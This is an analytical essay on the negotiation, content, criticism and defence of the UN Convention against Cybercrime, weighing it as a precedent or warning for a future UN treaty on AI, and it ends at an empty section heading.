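# The UN Cybercrime Convention as a model or a warning for a UN treaty on AI

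## How the convention was proposed, negotiated and signed

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, also called the Hanoi Convention, is a treaty under which states agree to outlaw a common list of computer crimes and to help one another gather electronic evidence. Russia proposed it, the UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and governments began signing it in Hanoi in October 2025. Too few states have ratified it for it to take effect. At the signing ceremony, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it "a testament to the continued power of multilateralism to deliver solutions" (Mishra, *Sixty-Five Nations Sign First UN Treaty To Fight Cybercrime*, 2025). Civil society groups and large technology companies had attacked the text for years, arguing that it grants surveillance powers with weak safeguards.

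The UN has no binding rules on AI. It has a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly set up in 2025, but neither can bind governments. The cybercrime convention is the nearest precedent for a binding agreement. According to an October 2025 analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, it is the first binding UN treaty on information technology apart from a set of telecommunications regulations. Few authors have compared it with AI directly, so most of the lessons for an AI treaty have to be inferred from the negotiations.

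### How a UN treaty comes about

A treaty like this one starts with a General Assembly resolution that sets up a negotiating committee and gives it a mandate. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote, and the resolution passes if the yes votes outnumber the noes; abstentions don't count. The committee then drafts a text, usually over several years. It may decide by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects, or by a vote under rules the Assembly has set. The finished draft goes back to the Assembly for adoption, which fixes the wording but does not bind any state.

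After that, states join one at a time. A state signs the treaty to show that it intends to join. Ratification, which in many countries needs a vote in parliament, makes the treaty binding on the state once it is in force. A state can also attach reservations, which exclude or narrow particular clauses for that state. The cybercrime convention enters into force 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. The states that have ratified will then meet as a Conference of the States Parties to review how they carry it out.

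### The Budapest Convention and Russia's alternative

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, had already opened a cybercrime treaty for signature in Budapest in November 2001. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped to negotiate it. Other states can join the Budapest Convention, but the process is demanding. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo's *From Budapest to Hanoi*, an applicant must undergo a review of its criminal law, police powers and legal safeguards, then win the unanimous consent of the existing parties, and then a two-thirds vote of the Council's Committee of Ministers. Membership has still grown. *From Budapest to Hanoi* counted 78 parties in 2025, and Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* put the number at 82 by August 2026. The Council of Europe's *Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed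 thirteen more states that had been invited to join as of June 2026. China, India and Russia have not joined.

Russia was a member of the Council of Europe at the time and took part in the drafting, then became the only member never to sign. It said it objected to Article 32 as a threat to sovereignty, because the article lets investigators in one country, in limited cases, reach data stored in another without going through that country's government. The analysis in Just Security rejects that explanation, partly because G8 ministers had agreed the same provision at a meeting in Moscow in 1999. It argues that Russia wanted a treaty confirming each government's control over what its citizens see online, and had little interest in working with foreign police. This is a hostile reading, but Russia's own statements support the claim about control. When the UN approved the talks, the Russian Foreign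 Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019) welcomed a gain for "digital sovereignty" over states' "information space".

Other governments also had complaints about the Budapest Convention. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo cite a view in parts of the Global South that it was a European club, and note that some former colonies thought it showed too little regard for their sovereignty. South Africa signed it but never ratified it. These complaints probably won Russia more votes at the UN than enthusiasm for its ideas about information control did.

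Russia took almost a decade to get to that vote. It lobbied unsuccessfully for a UN cybercrime treaty at a UN crime congress in Salvador, Brazil, in April 2010. As a compromise, states created an expert group to study the matter. The group met seven times between 2011 and 2021 but never agreed on whether a treaty was needed. In October 2017 Russia sent UN member states a complete draft, which, according to Meduza, covered even administrative offences. It then bypassed the expert group and went to the General Assembly.

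### Resolution 74/247

On 27 December 2019 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 74/247, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2020), which Russia had drafted and 46 other states had co-sponsored. The resolution set up an Ad Hoc Committee, open to all member states, to write a "comprehensive international convention" on the subject. The resolution's preamble mentions AI in a line about the risk of emerging technologies being misused.

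The UN General Assembly's voting record for the resolution (2019) shows 79 states in favour, 60 against, 33 abstaining and 21 not voting. Russia, China, India, Iran, Indonesia, South Africa, Egypt, Nigeria, Kenya and Singapore voted yes. Every EU member voted no, as did the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Israel, Ukraine and some smaller developing states, such as Paraguay, Cabo Verde and Tonga. Brazil, Mexico, Argentina, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines abstained. Support had fallen since the vote in the Assembly's Third Committee, which considered the text first and approved it by 88 to 58 with 34 abstentions, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry.

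Cherith Norman Chalet, the US deputy ambassador, told the Assembly there was "no consensus among member states on the need or value" of a new treaty, and that it was wrong to decide before the expert group had given its advice, the Indian newspaper Udayavani reported. Russia replied that the new committee would have to take the experts' work into account. Seventy-nine states, about two-fifths of the membership, opened treaty talks against the wishes of most of the West. The same procedure would allow a majority to open talks on AI over US objections, though it could not make the United States join the resulting treaty.

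### The fight over the committee's rules

The pandemic delayed the committee's first organisational meeting from August 2020 to May 2021. There it elected an Algerian ambassador, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, as chair, despite opposition from the United States and Europe, which saw her as the candidate of Russia and its allies. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, who are critical of the Russian position, judge that she was fair-minded.

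The more consequential dispute came two weeks later, over how the committee would make decisions. Russia proposed a resolution under which the committee would seek consensus but fall back on the Assembly's ordinary rules, so that, in its delegate's words, "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus". Many delegations complained that Russia had rushed the text in during consultations. Brazil proposed an amendment requiring a two-thirds majority of those present and voting for any substantive decision if consensus failed. The chair would first have to declare that every effort to agree was exhausted. China, Cuba and Syria spoke against the amendment, while the EU and the United States backed it. It passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*.

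The 79 yes votes of 2019 were 57 per cent of the yes and no votes cast. That was enough to start the talks, and under a simple majority it could have been enough to write the treaty as well. Under the amendment's two-thirds rule, the same coalition would have fallen short, and the 60 states that had voted no could have blocked any text they disliked if they held together. One or two holdouts could not have blocked anything. The voting rule therefore mattered before anyone had negotiated an article. If the convention has a procedural lesson for AI talks, I think this is the strongest rival to the usual advice about drafting.

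 Put more plainly, whoever sets the voting rule for an AI committee will already have settled much of what its treaty can contain.

A British amendment, which passed by 82 to 33 with 43 abstentions, removed a clause that would have let any single state block a particular non-governmental group from attending. The Assembly then adopted the amended resolution without a vote.

### From the first session to adoption

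UN General Assembly resolution 75/282 (2021) called for at least six ten-day sessions, alternating between New York and Vienna from January 2022, with a draft ready for the Assembly session that began in 2023. The talks did not open until the end of February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. According to Just Security, Russia's delegate listed state sovereignty, non-interference and human rights as the principles that should guide the treaty, which most people in the room found cynical.

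The negotiating states formed three groups. China, Russia and a small circle of allies wanted a long list of crimes, while states close to the Budapest Convention wanted a short one with firm human rights protections. A middle group, including South Africa and the Caribbean states, mainly wanted technical help and access to cooperation. Bannelier and Lostri describe these positions in *So Close, So Far* (2024), written after the February 2024 session, which was meant to be the last, had ended without a treaty. By then delegates had met for seven two-week sessions, some with working days of more than 14 hours, and they still disagreed on the treaty's title, which crimes to include, how far cooperation should reach and what safeguards to require.

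Part of the disagreement was over the word "comprehensive" in the committee's 2019 mandate. Russia argued that it obliged the committee to cover all or many crimes committed with information technology, and submitted definitions from the Oxford and Collins dictionaries to support this reading. The chair suspended the session and asked for ten more days. Bannelier and Lostri doubted that a compromise between the opposing positions was worth having, but pointed out that Russia, having started the process, had no interest in its failure.

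At the negotiating committee's resumed session in August 2024, Iran, with Russian support, forced votes on the human rights clauses and lost them. States agreed on a short list of offences and left the others Russia wanted to a possible protocol, and the committee approved the draft. They also compromised on the title. Russia thought the word "cybercrime" was too narrow, so the official name has a long second half about "information and communications technology systems". On 24 December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote, five years after 60 states had opposed negotiating it.

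The treaty has three main parts. States must criminalise eleven acts, including illegal access to computer systems, online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the sharing of intimate images without consent. They must give their police powers to preserve, search, seize and intercept electronic data, and these powers have drawn most of the criticism. They must also cooperate across borders, including by sharing electronic evidence of any "serious crime", defined as an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

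### Signatures and ratifications

Seventy-one states and the European Union signed the convention in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025. According to the United Nations, this was one of the largest turnouts in a decade for the opening of a treaty deposited with the Secretary-General. By December 2026 the convention had 96 signatories and three ratifications (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026).

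The official records support Propp's figure of 96, except that the UN's total includes the European Union, which is not a country. The UN Treaty Collection's status list, *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, showed 79 signatories in July 2026. The log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* adds 16 more by 25 September, including India, Indonesia, Norway and the Netherlands, for a total of 95. *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency RAPSI, gave 96 in mid-November. Comparing these lists with the 2019 voting record shows that at least 28 of the 60 states that voted against opening the talks have since signed.

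Qatar ratified the convention in February 2026, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam followed in April, and no other state has since. All three voted yes in 2019 and have opted out of the clause that lets disputes go to the International Court of Justice. Qatar has also rejected three of the eleven offences, those on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, as contrary to Islamic law and its national values. In May 2026 Carl Thayer, an Australian political scientist, thought the fortieth ratification might arrive before signing closes on 31 December, according to Việt Nam News' *Hà Nội Convention puts Việt Nam at forefront of cybercrime fight*. With 37 ratifications still needed in December, it almost certainly won't. Slow ratification is normal for treaties, and thirteen months after the signing ceremony it is too early either to call the convention a failure or to cite it as working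 law.

States have yet to agree on rules of procedure for the future Conference of the States Parties. The Ad Hoc Committee failed to settle them in January 2026, mainly because of a dispute over the role of non-governmental groups, as Anjum and Abdalla explain in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (2026).

The United States sent its ambassador to the Hanoi ceremony but did not sign. The State Department told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty", and more than a year later the United States has still not signed. If it misses the December deadline for signing, it can still join by accession, a single step with the same effect as ratification. Russia signed on the first day. Meduza reports that the Russian government plans to send the convention to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations whose extent is not yet known and a separate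 statement objecting to the title.

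## The case that it is a warning: surveillance powers and weak safeguards

Critics who treat the convention as a warning object more to its police powers than to its eleven offences. They argue that governments accepted firm duties to collect and share data and left most of the protections to national law. These critics were not writing about AI, but negotiators could make the same choice in a treaty on any technology.

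### The investigative powers

Chapter IV of the convention (Council of the European Union, 2025) requires every state that joins to give its authorities six powers over electronic data. In the table, "traffic data" means the record of a communication (who contacted whom, when, and by what route), not its content.

| Article | What the authorities must be able to do | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Order someone to preserve specified stored data | 90 days, renewable |
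| 26 | Quickly obtain enough traffic data to trace a communication's path | Applies to data under a preservation order |
| 27 | Order a person in the country to hand over stored data, and a provider serving the country to hand over subscriber details | The person or provider must possess or control the data |
| 28 | Search systems, seize or copy data, and make data inaccessible | Systems and data in the country |
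| 29 | Collect traffic data live, or make a provider do it | Specified communications; states may reserve the power for chosen offences |
| 30 | Intercept content live, or make a provider do it | Specified communications; serious offences chosen by national law |

Article 28(4) requires states to let police order "any person who has knowledge about the functioning" of a system, or of the measures protecting its data, to supply the information they need for a search, "as is reasonable". This power alarmed both companies and human rights officials. The UN human rights office warned in its *Submission of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner* (2024) that a state could use the clause to demand encryption keys or details of unrepaired software flaws, and could direct the order at an individual employee.

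Several of these powers come with secrecy duties. Anyone who receives a preservation order must keep it confidential for as long as national law requires. Under articles 29 and 30, providers must also conceal that live collection or interception took place, and neither article sets an end date for this duty.

The powers apply to far more than the offences the convention defines. Under article 23, states must also apply them to any other crime committed with a computer system and to the collection of electronic evidence of "any criminal offence". Police investigating a burglary, for example, could use them to collect data from the suspect's phone. OHCHR pointed out that police could also use the search powers to investigate insults to a monarch. Only the power to intercept content is limited to serious offences.

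The bar for sharing evidence across borders is higher, but Article 35 still covers the convention's eleven offences and any "serious crime", meaning one with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Russia and the other delegations were aware of this breadth. According to *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024), access to electronic evidence drove the negotiations and was the main objective of many countries.

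### One request, followed through the treaty

Suppose the convention is in force and states A and B have both ratified it. State A punishes online criticism of officials with up to five years in prison. One critic uses an email account run by a company in state B, and A asks B for the messages and login records.

The request passes the serious-crime test because the offence carries five years, more than the required four. The definition contains no test of what the person did. Human Rights Watch (2024) objected to this before the final session, because a government can make any offence qualify by raising the sentence. OHCHR had proposed two conditions that the offence carry four years in both countries and that it involve death or bodily harm, financial crime or coercion. Negotiators adopted neither condition, though the second would have stopped A's request.

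A would probably begin by asking B to freeze the account's data so that the critic could not delete it. Article 42 provides for freezes of at least 60 days, and A can ask B not to tell the critic. At this stage, B cannot require that the act be a crime in both countries (dual criminality) unless it has reserved the right to do so for offences outside the convention's list. Without that reservation, B can refuse only on a few of the grounds that apply to the later request for the data itself.

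Any existing mutual legal assistance treaty between A and B governs that later request, unless they agree otherwise. If they have none, article 40 applies, and its paragraph 8 allows B to decline when dual criminality is absent. So if criticising an official is legal in B, B may refuse A's request or help anyway "at its discretion". If B punishes the same conduct, article 35(3) treats dual criminality as met even where the two laws use different names for the offence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, had this situation in mind when it warned that the treaty "legitimizes collaborative abuses" (EFF 2024).

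B may also refuse under article 40(21) if helping would harm its sovereignty, security, public order or other essential interests, or if its own law would forbid the same step in a similar domestic case. Article 40(22) frees B from any obligation to help if it has "substantial grounds" for believing that A wants to prosecute or punish someone for, among other things, their political opinions. A prosecution under a law against criticising officials fits that description well. But article 40(22) does not forbid B from helping.

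Refusing a request takes more work than agreeing to it. B must give reasons for any refusal, and before refusing under article 40(21) it must consult A about whether it could help on certain conditions. If B agrees, the convention doesn't require it to explain its decision to anyone, and A can require it to keep the request confidential, so the critic might never find out.

A lawyer for the critic could argue that B is legally bound to refuse. Article 6 requires states to carry out the convention consistently with their human rights obligations, which most states have accepted in other treaties. The argument is good, but B's own officials and courts would decide it, and the convention creates no body to which the critic could appeal.

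Some provisions limit the damage. A could not use the convention to extradite the critic, because article 37 covers only the eleven offences. B need only "endeavour" to help with live interception, and A may not use the evidence in a different case without B's consent. B can therefore protect the critic if it wants to, but it can also help A and cite a UN treaty as its legal basis. The convention probably matters most where B has no strong view, or where a busy justice ministry processes requests without close review.

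### Human rights objections and the defence

Human Rights Watch's *New UN Cybercrime Treaty Primed for Abuse* (2024) lists activities that many governments already treat as serious offences: criticism of the government, peaceful protest, same-sex relationships, investigative journalism and whistleblowing. It calls the convention's safeguards "limited" and says that many are optional and others unenforceable. EFF (2025) is most worried about people who have fled abroad. Records of who called whom routinely cross borders, and a government could use them to monitor its critics in exile and pressure their families.

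Access Now, another digital rights group, wanted the text to require that surveillance be lawful, necessary and proportionate, but Article 24 names only proportionality. Access Now told delegates in its *Oral Statement* (2024) that a bad treaty was no better than none, because its standards would influence international law even if few states joined.

OHCHR's view was more mixed. It welcomed articles 6 and 40(22), and the removal of broadly worded offences on extremism and hate speech. But it wanted articles 28(4), 29 and 30 deleted. It also wanted states to be required to refuse assistance if dual criminality was missing, the offence was political, or there was reason to believe that helping could contribute to human rights abuses. The adopted text kept articles 28(4), 29 and 30 and left refusal optional.

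Defenders answer that critics underrate the convention's safeguards. In its *Joint Statement on the Adoption of the UN Convention Against Cybercrime* (2025), the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, credits the convention with "robust safeguards". Besides the general duty in article 6, the article's second paragraph rules out any reading of the convention that permits the suppression of rights such as free expression, belief and peaceful assembly. Article 24 requires each state to place the Chapter IV powers under legal safeguards that protect human rights, and to apply the same safeguards when acting for a foreign government. Where appropriate, these must include review by a court or another independent body and the right to an effective remedy.

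Propp and Kennedy-Mayo find that these protections go beyond those in the UN's earlier conventions on organised crime and corruption. They report that many governments consider them at least comparable to those in the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe's own cybercrime staff judged the new treaty "largely consistent" with Budapest and thought it contained the minimum safeguards needed for cooperation.

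The comparison with the Budapest Convention favours the UN convention's defenders on police powers. Budapest also provides for search, production orders, live collection and interception. *Confusion & Contradiction in the UN 'Cybercrime' Convention* (Adams and Podair, 2024) describes Budapest as limited to specific computer offences, but that is true only of the acts it outlaws. The preamble in the Council of Europe text refers to electronic evidence "of a criminal offence", and the articles on police powers and mutual assistance use the same phrase with no four-year minimum. The UN convention's rule on sharing evidence across borders is narrower on paper because it has that minimum.

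The safeguards in article 24 are somewhat weaker than those in article 15 of the Budapest Convention, from which they were adapted. In a submission to the July 2024 session, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord (2024), an alliance of more than 150 companies, noted that the drafters had dropped the requirement that protection be "adequate", removed the names of specific human rights treaties and made the list of safeguards subject to national law. The drafters had also added the right to a remedy, which the companies welcomed. Microsoft complained separately that the words "under its domestic law" had weakened the article, but Budapest's version contains them too.

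These differences in wording matter less than the difference in membership. Budapest's members vet each applicant, whereas any state can join the UN convention. Its Article 24 mostly requires governments to apply their own safeguards, so how well it protects people depends on whether their country has independent courts. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo point out that Budapest also has two decades of interpretation and a committee of its members to oversee it.

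The UN convention also has no provision for suspending a state that abuses it. Nineteen organisations raised this in Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). They urged governments not to sign, but asked any that did to insist on dual criminality for every request, use their rights of refusal and publish figures on the requests they receive. The convention permits all three measures and the advice is sound, but the governments most likely to follow it are the ones the organisations are least worried about.

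### Secret demands and conflicting laws

Companies shared many of these objections and added others. Their main complaint was about secrecy. The Tech Accord argued that states could keep their use of the convention's powers secret forever, so people whose data was shared could never challenge it. In its hypothetical example, a government invents an offence and asks a second country to track a phone number in real time, without disclosing that the phone belongs to a visiting official from a third country. The local provider may notice that the phone is foreign, but the convention doesn't guarantee it a right to object, and the official's own government never hears of the request.

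Microsoft proposed requiring advance notice to a third country whenever a request concerned its residents or data stored on its territory, but the final text doesn't require this. Microsoft also warned that article 28(4) would let police order technical staff travelling abroad to reveal how their employer's systems work. Both submissions described live collection and interception as optional under the July 2024 draft. Under the adopted articles, states "shall" provide for them, so the text moved further from what the companies wanted.

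A second business complaint concerned conflicts of law. A production order under article 27 can cover any data that a person in the country controls, even if the data is stored elsewhere. A company with offices in two countries could therefore be ordered in one to release files that the other forbids it to disclose. Microsoft said the draft offered no way to resolve such conflicts. Article 36 helps only in part, because it excuses a government from sending personal data abroad in breach of its own data protection law but does not protect a company whose local office has received a direct order. In *Global business urges governments to reject new international cybercrime treaty* (2024), the International Chamber of Commerce asked governments to reject the finished text.

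Defenders can again point to the Budapest Convention, which imposes the same secrecy on providers during live collection and interception. The Tech Accord acknowledged that article 28(4) also draws heavily on a Budapest clause, though the UN version extends it to the seizure and removal of data. The UN convention does not require permanent secrecy, so a state can pass a law requiring police to inform people once an investigation ends. A narrower form of the companies' objection still holds, because a state that never informs anyone breaks no explicit rule, and the right to a remedy is of little use to someone who does not know about the search.

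### Security researchers

Security researchers look for weaknesses in computer systems so that the owners can repair them, often without asking first. Article 7 requires states to outlaw intentional access to a system "without right". States may, but need not, limit the crime to people with dishonest or criminal intent. Article 11 protects people who possess hacking tools for "authorized testing". Article 53 lists recognition of researchers' work as an optional measure, on whatever conditions national law sets.

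Access Now objected that much useful research is done without prior authorisation. Microsoft said that well-meaning researchers would inevitably be prosecuted, and that some already faced legal action for reporting flaws responsibly. According to the Tech Accord, researchers had written to delegates in February 2024 about the likely chilling effect on their work. The alliance asked negotiators to change "may" to "shall" in article 7, which would have made bad intent a condition of the crime everywhere, but they kept "may".

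Mailyn Fidler, a law professor at the University of New Hampshire, argues in *Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (2025) that the convention's reference to "criminal" intent, which Budapest lacks, does not widen the offence. The phrase belongs to an optional clause that narrows it, and both treaties allow states to punish intentional access without any bad motive. Adams and Podair had argued that the phrase would help governments target journalists. Fidler's reading defeats the claim that the UN text is worse than Budapest on this point, but it does not resolve researchers' complaint, which applies to both treaties. The Tech Accord adds that Budapest's official explanatory report treats public-interest work such as security research as access with right. Researchers' legal protection under the UN convention will depend largely on whether national legislators write in a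 similar exception.

### Procedure as the larger change

Fidler thinks the argument over offences and great-power influence has drawn attention away from the convention's procedural rules, where it departs most from the Budapest Convention. Some of the changes are restrictive, such as more explicit grounds for refusing extradition, including that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions. Others expand state power, such as article 22, which allows a state to claim jurisdiction over an offence committed abroad because the victim was one of its nationals.

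The largest change concerns mutual legal assistance. Budapest mostly relies on assistance treaties that its members have negotiated elsewhere and supplies only a few basic rules for members that have none. Even after joining Budapest, many countries therefore still needed a treaty with the United States, whose companies hold vast amounts of the world's electronic evidence. The United States has agreed to relatively few such treaties. The UN convention includes a detailed assistance procedure that covers serious crimes of every kind. Fidler calls the result "essentially a global MLAT" (mutual legal assistance treaty).

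This helps to explain why two treaties with such similar powers could work so differently. If state B in the earlier example were the United States and had no assistance treaty with A, the US Justice Department could dismiss A's request today without much thought. Under the convention, the department would have to consider the request and give reasons if it refused. Adams, a former senior official in that department, and Podair fear that this shifts the burden onto governments that respect the rule of law, which would need "substantial grounds" to allege political persecution. They overstate the difficulty, because the United States could refuse simply on the ground that criticising an official is not a crime there. They are more convincing when they argue that Washington would find it harder to persuade other countries to reject such requests once it had endorsed a treaty that allows them.

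The convention is not in force, so no government has yet made a request under it. The critics base their forecasts on its wording and on how governments have used their national cybercrime laws. Fidler's argument does not depend on predicting abuse. A state that already belongs to the Budapest Convention and ratifies the UN convention assuming it adds little will take on a duty to answer evidence requests from every other state that joins, including states with which it had chosen not to make an assistance treaty.

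## The case that it is a model: broad agreement and a narrower text

Defenders of the process base their case on the fact that governments that had voted against opening the talks took part anyway and helped write a treaty that differs greatly from the one Russia proposed. Just Security's *The Promise and Peril of the U.N. Convention Against Cybercrime* concludes that a coalition of democratic countries largely determined the outcome, with Canada, New Zealand and Mexico prominent on human rights. It also credits the companies, academics and campaign groups that attended the sessions, many of which later rejected the treaty.

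### The offences Russia lost

Russia submitted a full draft in 2021. Meduza compared it with the adopted text and listed eleven offences that negotiators had removed. The adopted convention contains eleven other offences.

| Subject | Struck from Russia's draft | In the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and speech | Extremism; incitement to subversive or armed activity; rehabilitating Nazism or justifying genocide; using digital information to mislead users | None |
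| Terrorism and trafficking | Terrorism; drugs; weapons; counterfeit medicines | None |
| Harm to people | Inducing suicide; drawing minors into dangerous acts | Child sexual abuse material; grooming; sharing intimate images without consent |
| Computers and data | None | Illegal access; illegal interception; interference with data; interference with systems; misuse of devices |
| Property and money | Copyright infringement | Forgery; theft or fraud; laundering the proceeds of crime |

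A government could easily have used several of the dropped offences against its critics. EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's vision for a cybercrime treaty* singled out the draft's article on misleading users as open to various interpretations. The draft also barred reservations to some offences, including incitement to subversive activity, so any state that joined would have had to outlaw it.

Complaints from the losing side suggest that the change was real. The Russian Federation (2024) told the final session that the draft left out the most dangerous crimes, above all terrorism and extremism. Cuba regretted that it did not cover hate messages or attempts to overthrow the state, according to the unofficial transcript in Digital Watch's *(16th meeting) Reconvened concluding session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2024).

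The shorter list also means that states can use the convention to confiscate the proceeds of fewer crimes. It does not limit the sharing of evidence, which still extends to "extremism" where the penalty is high enough. Canada and New Zealand tried to narrow evidence sharing too, but too few states supported them. Walker and Oliveira report that all but a few governments accepted this broad scope from early on, so Russia did not have to force it on reluctant democracies.

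Article 4 also covers some of the deleted subjects indirectly. It requires states to ensure that crimes they already outlaw under other UN treaties, such as drug trafficking, remain crimes when people commit them through computer systems. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reproduces the article's second paragraph, which prevents this requirement from making them offences under the convention itself.

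### Iran's attempts to delete the safeguards

On 8 August 2024 the chair asked the committee to approve the finished draft by consensus. Iran objected and forced seven votes on deleting parts of it. Three of the votes concerned the main human rights clauses: article 6(2) on the suppression of rights, article 24 on safeguards for police powers, and article 40(22) on refusing discriminatory or politically motivated requests. The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists the states on each side.

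| Clause | Delete | Keep | Abstain | States that voted to delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6(2) | 23 | 102 | 26 | Burkina Faso, Central African Republic, Chad, Egypt, India, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Libya, Malaysia, Mali, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Niger, North Korea, Oman, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Yemen, Zambia, Zimbabwe |
| 24 | 11 | 110 | 30 | Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Niger, Russia, Sudan, Syria, Venezuela |
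| 40(22) | 25 | 109 | 17 | Belarus, Cameroon, China, Cuba, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, Eritrea, India, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Libya, Mali, Mauritania, Nicaragua, Niger, Nigeria, North Korea, Russia, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Syria, Uganda, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |

The majorities extended well beyond the West. Only 60 states had opposed opening the talks in 2019, so at least 42 of the 102 that voted to keep article 6(2) had not been among the opponents. South Africa, which had voted to open the talks, voted to keep all three clauses. Kenya and Singapore, which had also voted to open the talks, abstained on article 6(2) and voted to keep the other two.

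Opposition had also weakened during the year. In January the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research organisation in Geneva, named 14 states that opposed explicit references to human rights (GI-TOC, 2024). In August only six of them voted to delete article 24, and India voted to keep it. The article defers to national law, which probably made it easier to accept.

Iran objected that article 40(22) set a new precedent in mutual legal assistance. According to CADE, China and Iraq had argued that human rights should not hinder cooperation against crime. New Zealand, Canada and others replied that leaving human rights out would make cooperation harder. Canada had proposed the wording of article 6(2) on behalf of 66 states and the EU, and New Zealand had proposed article 40(22). The coalition did not get everything it wanted. Costa Rica, supported by France, Canada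 and the United States, wanted states to be able to refuse requests over political offences, but Russia, Nigeria and Pakistan opposed the idea and it failed.

The four remaining votes concerned child sexual abuse material and intimate images. The chair ruled that deleting a passage required a two-thirds majority. Iran suggested that the drafter of a disputed clause should have to call the vote, which would have required two-thirds to keep it. The three human rights clauses would have survived under either reading of the voting rule, but Article 14(3) would have failed under Iran's. The article lets a state limit the offence to material that shows a real person or is visual, and Iran and the Democratic Republic of the Congo considered it a loophole. Ninety-four states voted to keep it and 51 to delete it, which left it three votes short of two-thirds.

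Iran lost all seven votes, then let the committee approve the text without a vote and signed the convention in Hanoi. Defenders see this as the process working as it should, because governments that lost on points they cared about stayed in the negotiations and signed the result.

### What developing countries and their partners gained

Developing countries had a seat in these talks, which they did not have when the Council of Europe drafted the Budapest Convention. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) lists 15 officers for the committee's current work, three from each of the UN's five regional groups, with a Brazilian ambassador as chair. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) argues that African leadership, including the Algerian chair of the drafting talks, made the convention more credible on the continent. Only 13 African countries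 have ratified the Budapest Convention.

Many of these governments wanted practical help. After the vote, Jamaica's delegate, speaking for 14 Caribbean states, praised the convention's chapter on technical assistance and its new framework for obtaining electronic evidence from abroad. The convention also sets up a network of contact points that police can reach at any hour.

Countries had equal seats in the negotiations but not equal influence. Chatham House found that most of the submissions that shaped the text came from Western countries, and that the Budapest Convention was a main source of guidance. The assistance chapter is also lopsided. According to Walker and Oliveira, it mostly covers the ability of police to track and collect data, and offers no training in judicial oversight. A poor country could therefore get help with surveillance but none for the judges who are supposed to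 control it. Negotiators also removed provisions for training on human rights.

European governments also wanted evidence from abroad. In *Commission signed UN Convention to step up the fight against cybercrime* (2025), the European Commission emphasised the exchange of electronic evidence and extradition, and said the convention protected fundamental rights effectively. A Commission statement quoted in Agence Europe's *European Commission signs United Nations Convention against Cybercrime on behalf of EU* says the treaty opens cooperation with 115 UN members outside the Budapest Convention. Few of those states are likely to join Budapest soon, so this wider cooperation is a better argument for the UN treaty than any comparison of the two texts.

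Defenders also point out that Britain, Australia, France and the EU signed in Hanoi alongside Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. Ian Tennant, of the Global Initiative, found about as much enthusiasm there among the Western countries that had opposed the talks as among the countries that had started them. He took the signatures to mean that Western concerns had been allayed. That goes too far, because Britain and Australia also argued that signing would let them influence how others carry out the treaty, and a country can sign for that reason while still distrusting the text. Tennant himself noted that the only head of government present was Viet Nam's and that China sent its local chargé d'affaires.

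### The dispute over who may attend

Just Security described the negotiation of rules for the Conference of the States Parties as the convention's first test. The talks that failed in Vienna in January 2026, after a week, were mostly about who could observe the Conference's work.

The secretariat had based its draft on the rules for the UN conventions against organised crime and corruption. In those, rule 16 covers intergovernmental organisations, such as Interpol, and rule 17 covers non-governmental groups. The draft's rule 17 would set which groups can attend, which meetings are open to them, whether they can speak and what documents they receive. Thirteen organisations set out their objections in Global Partners Digital's *Joint Civil Society Statement on the Draft Rules of Procedure* (2026). Under the draft, a single state's objection would send a group's application to the full Conference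 for a decision. Observers could speak only if the president invited them. One version would also admit only groups that had existed for a minimum number of years, and could require criminal record certificates issued by governments.

The EU, Japan and some Latin American states wanted automatic entry for groups with consultative status at the UN's Economic and Social Council. Russia, Iran, North Korea and the African Group wanted stricter vetting. According to Tennant, the obstacle to agreement was access to subsidiary bodies, the smaller working groups that deal with individual issues. Any serious discussion of a government's record would probably take place there.

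In his last proposal, the chair, Eduardo Paes Saboia of Brazil, tried to get around the problem by making the Conference's plenary meetings public by default and leaving the status of subsidiary bodies open to interpretation. Egypt rejected the proposal on behalf of the African Group, and Saboia closed the item. He asked "what is the purpose of having a convention" if states were going to work like this. Russia's delegate replied that the outcome was "not a negative one" and showed that states took their legal obligations seriously, according to the United Nations machine transcript. The committee will try again from 18 to 29 January 2027.

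This result weakens the case for the process more than a procedural delay normally would. Fifty-three outside organisations attended the January session, and campaign groups and companies had attended throughout the drafting. The same groups could now be shut out of the meetings that examine how governments use their new powers. The 2024 coalition also failed to hold. African states that had voted to keep the human rights clauses belong to the group that rejected the compromise on access. Just Security had suggested that democracies might call a vote on the issue, but with the African Group against them, they would have struggled to reach a two-thirds majority.

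### What happened to the earlier crime treaties

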